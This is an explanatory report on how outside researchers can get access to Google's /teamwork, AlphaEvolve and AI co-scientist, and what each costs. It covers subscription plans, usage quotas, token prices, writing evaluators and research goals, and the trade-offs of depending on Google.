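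Google first offered /teamwork on 19 May, as a preview that subscribers to Google AI Ultra, which cost $200 a month, could use without applying. Some were unsure whether they qualified. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a thread on Google's developer forum, an Australian user asked whether the requirement meant the plan that costs $345 a month in local currency. Google did not name a plan in its August update on Teamwork. On 13 November, Google Research opened the command to outside users more generally.

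Google had opened other discovery systems to outsiders before /teamwork. By November, AlphaEvolve had been generally available for four months, and scientists had been able to register for Hypothesis Generation for about six. Unlike the Google Labs tools, /teamwork gave immediate access to anyone willing to pay.

### The position in early December 2026

Antigravity has a free plan with tight limits, and individuals can get more use by subscribing to one of Google's AI plans. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Plans, AI Credits & Overages Explained* lists the US prices at the end of October as $19.99 a month for Google AI Pro and $99.99 or $199.99 for the two sizes of Google AI Ultra. Businesses pay from $30 per user per month through Google Cloud, according to Cornelißen.

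The table combines these prices with the terms Google has announced for the other two systems. The entries for AI co-scientist date from May.

| | /teamwork | AlphaEvolve | AI co-scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Outside users of Antigravity, but Google has not said on which plan | Any Google Cloud customer | Scientists who register on Google Labs, once Google admits them; some organizations through a private preview |
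| Price | Antigravity costs individuals $0 to $199.99 a month and businesses $30 or more per user | None given at launch | None given at launch |
| Limits | Quotas per week and, on Pro and Ultra, per five hours | None given at launch | Gradual admission |
| Where the work runs | Commands on the user's computer, models on Google's servers | Models on Google's servers, evaluator wherever the customer likes | Google's servers |
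| What the user supplies | A description of the project | A seed program and an evaluator | A research goal in words |

The biggest gap in the table is which plan /teamwork requires. Cornelißen looked for this in Google's announcement and on Antigravity's pricing page in mid-November and found it in neither. Google last clearly stated a requirement for the preview, which needed the Ultra plan.

The quotas may matter more than the official requirement. In May, Google Antigravity warned that a couple of /teamwork tasks would use up the weekly quota on the $199.99 plan, and that a complex first task probably wouldn't finish. A week's quota would cover between half a task and two tasks. That plan allows 20 times as much use as Pro, so a Pro subscriber who didn't pay extra would need 10 to 40 weeks to finish one task.

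These figures are rough, because Google has changed its models since May and may have changed its quotas. But even if they are off by a factor of five, a cheap plan allows enough use to try /teamwork but not to rely on it.

### How the quotas work

A quota in Antigravity is an amount of model use, not a fixed number of requests. A simple task uses less of it than one that needs complex reasoning (Google, December 2025). Asking an agent to rename a variable uses very little of the quota, but a team that makes thousands of model calls can use it up overnight.

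On the paid plans, the quota refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. According to Agentpedia, the user can then wait, switch to another model, upgrade, or pay with AI credits, a prepaid balance that only Pro and Ultra subscribers can use. Someone on the free plan whose team stopped halfway could not buy credits to finish the job.

Google has tightened these rules at least twice. In December 2025, it announced the five-hour refills for Pro and Ultra without mentioning a weekly limit for either. In March 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported many complaints from Pro subscribers who suddenly had no quota left and had to wait nearly a week. Some said they had barely used the tool. Google's plans page then gave Pro a weekly limit and Ultra none. By May, when Google Antigravity published its warning about /teamwork, Ultra also had a weekly quota.

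TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026) reported on 5 December that Google had reset everyone's Gemini quotas as Antigravity reached five million weekly users. This helped anyone who had run out that week, but long projects are hard to plan around occasional resets.

Some people who tried the preview had problems besides quotas. In */teamwork-preview command not working*, another thread on the developer forum, several people, including an Ultra subscriber, reported that the command failed, though one had used it successfully a few days earlier. The error message indicated that Antigravity couldn't find a valid model for the subagents. One user tried several models and got the same error with each, but didn't list Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Google recommended. People usually post on support forums when something fails, so the thread can't show how common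 the fault was.

### What a project costs

At list prices, the operating system from the May demonstration would have cost $916.92, about as much as four and a half months of the most expensive plan. A subscription can be much cheaper. If a week's quota covers between half a task and two tasks, $199.99 a month pays for roughly two to nine tasks, at $23 to $92 each. Google didn't say how large the tasks in its warning were, so they may have been much smaller than an operating system.

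The choice of model can greatly change the cost. Google Antigravity warned of "a particularly hefty bill" for running the preview on any model other than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 4 Carbon is probably the strongest model that outsiders can now use in Antigravity. Google released it to Ultra subscribers and paying developers on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026). Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until the end of that month, and both prices have since doubled.

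On Carbon, the 339 million tokens of new input for the operating system would now cost $1,356. Even without output or stored text, that is more than the whole run cost on Flash. Carbon also tends to use more tokens than Gemini 4 Argon because it reasons for longer and checks more of its work. Google recommends Argon for most software engineering.

The main costs of an AlphaEvolve project are the model calls and the computing needed to test candidates. The model calls can be cheap. Gideoni and colleagues spent $20 per problem using a similar open-source system, though Google's own searches were probably much larger. The cost of testing depends almost entirely on the evaluator. Klarna tried nearly 6,000 candidates. If each had taken ten minutes on a machine that costs $2 an hour, the testing would have cost about $2,000. At 100 hours per candidate, which Novikov and colleagues consider feasible,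 it would have cost about $1.2 million.

The main expense of using AI co-scientist is usually testing its hypotheses. Making ten peptides at $200 to $500 each costs at least as much as ten months of the top Antigravity plan, excluding the staff and equipment needed to test them. A free hypothesis generator is therefore most useful to people who already have a laboratory.

### Writing an evaluator for AlphaEvolve

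AlphaEvolve takes the most preparation, because the user has to supply a seed program and an evaluator. Suppose a bakery wants shorter delivery routes. The seed program could visit the shops in alphabetical order. The evaluator would check that the van reaches every shop before it opens, then add up the kilometres. A programmer could write both in an afternoon, but only someone at the bakery knows that the van is too tall for one of the bridges. If the evaluator doesn't reject routes under that bridge, AlphaEvolve will probably produce one the van can't use.

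Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius specify that the evaluator should be deterministic, so that the same program always gets the same score. Counting kilometres on a map is deterministic, but measuring how long a program takes to run isn't, because other work on the computer can slow it down. Such noise matters more when a search compares many candidates. Suppose the measured time of a program typically varies by 2 percent, and AlphaEvolve produces 1,000 programs that are all equally fast. The luckiest will appear about 6 percent faster than the rest, and AlphaEvolve will build on it. Timing each program 25 times and taking the average reduces the false gain to a little over 1 percent, but makes the test take 25 times as long. The evaluator could instead count the instructions the processor carries out, which varies much less.

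The evaluator can run anywhere. The customer's computer requests new candidates from Google, tests them and sends back the scores. A bank could therefore test candidates on confidential payment records without uploading the records. It would still have to send Google the code it wants to improve and make sure nobody copies examples from the records into the prompt.

Users can also let an agent do some of this preparation. With Google's AlphaEvolve Skill, an agent in Antigravity or Anthropic's Claude Code can run AlphaEvolve experiments. If the bakery's owner can't program, they would still have to describe the routes and mention the bridge, but the agent could write the seed program and the evaluator and then start the search.

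AlphaEvolve and /teamwork have different websites, but they could be used together. A /teamwork project that involves a well-defined optimization problem could use AlphaEvolve for that part, since AlphaEvolve can try thousands of small changes more systematically than a team of agents usually would.

### Asking AI co-scientist a good question

AI co-scientist needs only a research goal, but its answers will be vague if the goal is vague. "Find a treatment for liver scarring" doesn't specify what kind of treatment the scientist could test. The scientist would get more useful answers by asking which existing drugs might reduce scarring by acting on a certain class of enzymes, and adding that the laboratory can test five of them on human liver cells within three months. Writing such a goal requires knowledge of the field and the laboratory's limits, but no programming.

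The scientist then has to judge the answers. A specialist can often tell within minutes that a proposed drug is too toxic or that somebody tested the idea ten years ago, but a beginner may find all the suggestions equally convincing.

### Judging what /teamwork produces

Of the three systems, /teamwork requires the least to get started. The user installs Antigravity on an ordinary computer, signs in and describes a project. People who don't program can choose a layout that hides the terminal and the code (Copes, 2026, *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*). Antigravity keeps files and runs commands on the user's computer, but it sends prompts and the relevant code to Google's servers.

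TecStudio reports that Antigravity is expanding its remote agents. If /teamwork can use them, users may no longer have to keep their computers awake during a run.

Getting a good result still takes skill. Google Antigravity describes the tasks suited to its agent teams as challenging but "well-specified", and notes that some problems in any complex software project become obvious only after the work has begun. Without the programming knowledge to recognize a wrong assumption and stop the team early, someone may use up a week's quota on the wrong program.

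Google's developers had a team of agents build a real-time messaging app and found it functional but less secure than commercial products. Few people can check whether a stranger could read their messages, though anyone can check whether the messages arrive. Users who can't check the app's security would be wise to treat it as a prototype or pay someone to review it. The developers also wondered whether agent teams would lead programmers to test and verify less of what they release.

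A /teamwork project is safest when a test suite or another independent check already exists. Users without one can try Deep Review, Google's AI tool for commenting on complex documents. It allows two free runs a week and might catch some errors in a long proof written in prose, but it doesn't replace an expert's reading.

### Who benefits

The argument for subscriptions is that they give access to scientists who don't have a partnership with Google. Before subscriptions, Gary Peltz at Stanford and José Penadés at Imperial College London used AI co-scientist as partners of Google, and Terence Tao worked with the company's researchers on AlphaEvolve. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias counted over 100 partner institutions. A mathematician at a small university was unlikely to get such a partnership, but she can now subscribe without writing a proposal or persuading Google that her problem is interesting.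 She can also work on questions Google would never choose, including ones that might embarrass it.

The top plan costs about $2,400 a year, which is low compared with most research costs and much less than a research assistant. For a laboratory that already has people who can judge the results, paying for a plan is an improvement over waiting for an invitation.

Google has also offered 10,000 academic researchers six free months on Antigravity's highest tier. If that tier is the $199.99 plan, the offer is worth about $1,200 per person, or $12 million in total at list prices. According to EconoTimes, researchers have to apply, and Google will choose among them based on eligibility and capacity. In October, Google had announced a separate scheme for up to 200 researchers in Europe. The News International's *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud grant European researchers access to frontier AI models*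 (2026) puts that scheme's computing credits at $3 million, or an average of $15,000 per researcher if all 200 places are filled. The average award would pay for about 16 runs the size of the operating system run.

The objection to these offers is that Google still decides who benefits. It selects the applicants who get free places, and after six months they have to pay or stop. A student in a country with low salaries may find even the $19.99 plan expensive, and it gives her a twentieth of the use that a well-funded competitor gets for ten times the price. OpenAI has a larger offer, free access to its models for 100,000 researchers, but according to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, it is limited to selected academic institutions. Competition between the two companies should help researchers, though probably less at universities that neither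 has selected.

Dependence on Google is a more serious problem for long projects. A laboratory that organized its work around the Ultra subscription in March, when the subscription had no weekly limit, had to reorganize by May. In July, Google Workspace, the company's email and document service for organizations, began withdrawing its own version of Ultra and suggested a separate enterprise platform to customers who wanted to keep using Antigravity. Such changes are not unusual for a young product, but a university that relies on one should expect to redo its arrangements every few months.

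Users can only partly switch to another company's models. Antigravity can run ordinary agents on Anthropic's Claude models, but Google offered the /teamwork preview with Gemini models. The AlphaEvolve Skill works in Claude Code, but AlphaEvolve still runs on Gemini. Open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, or even simple repeated sampling, make researchers less dependent on one company. A researcher with a good evaluator and little money should probably try these first.

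The subscription is most useful to people who have a hard problem, some money and a reliable way to check the answer. It is much less useful for checking Google's claims about the systems. A proper comparison would need 350 runs per method, and if each run cost as much as building the operating system did, testing a single method would cost about $320,000 at list prices.
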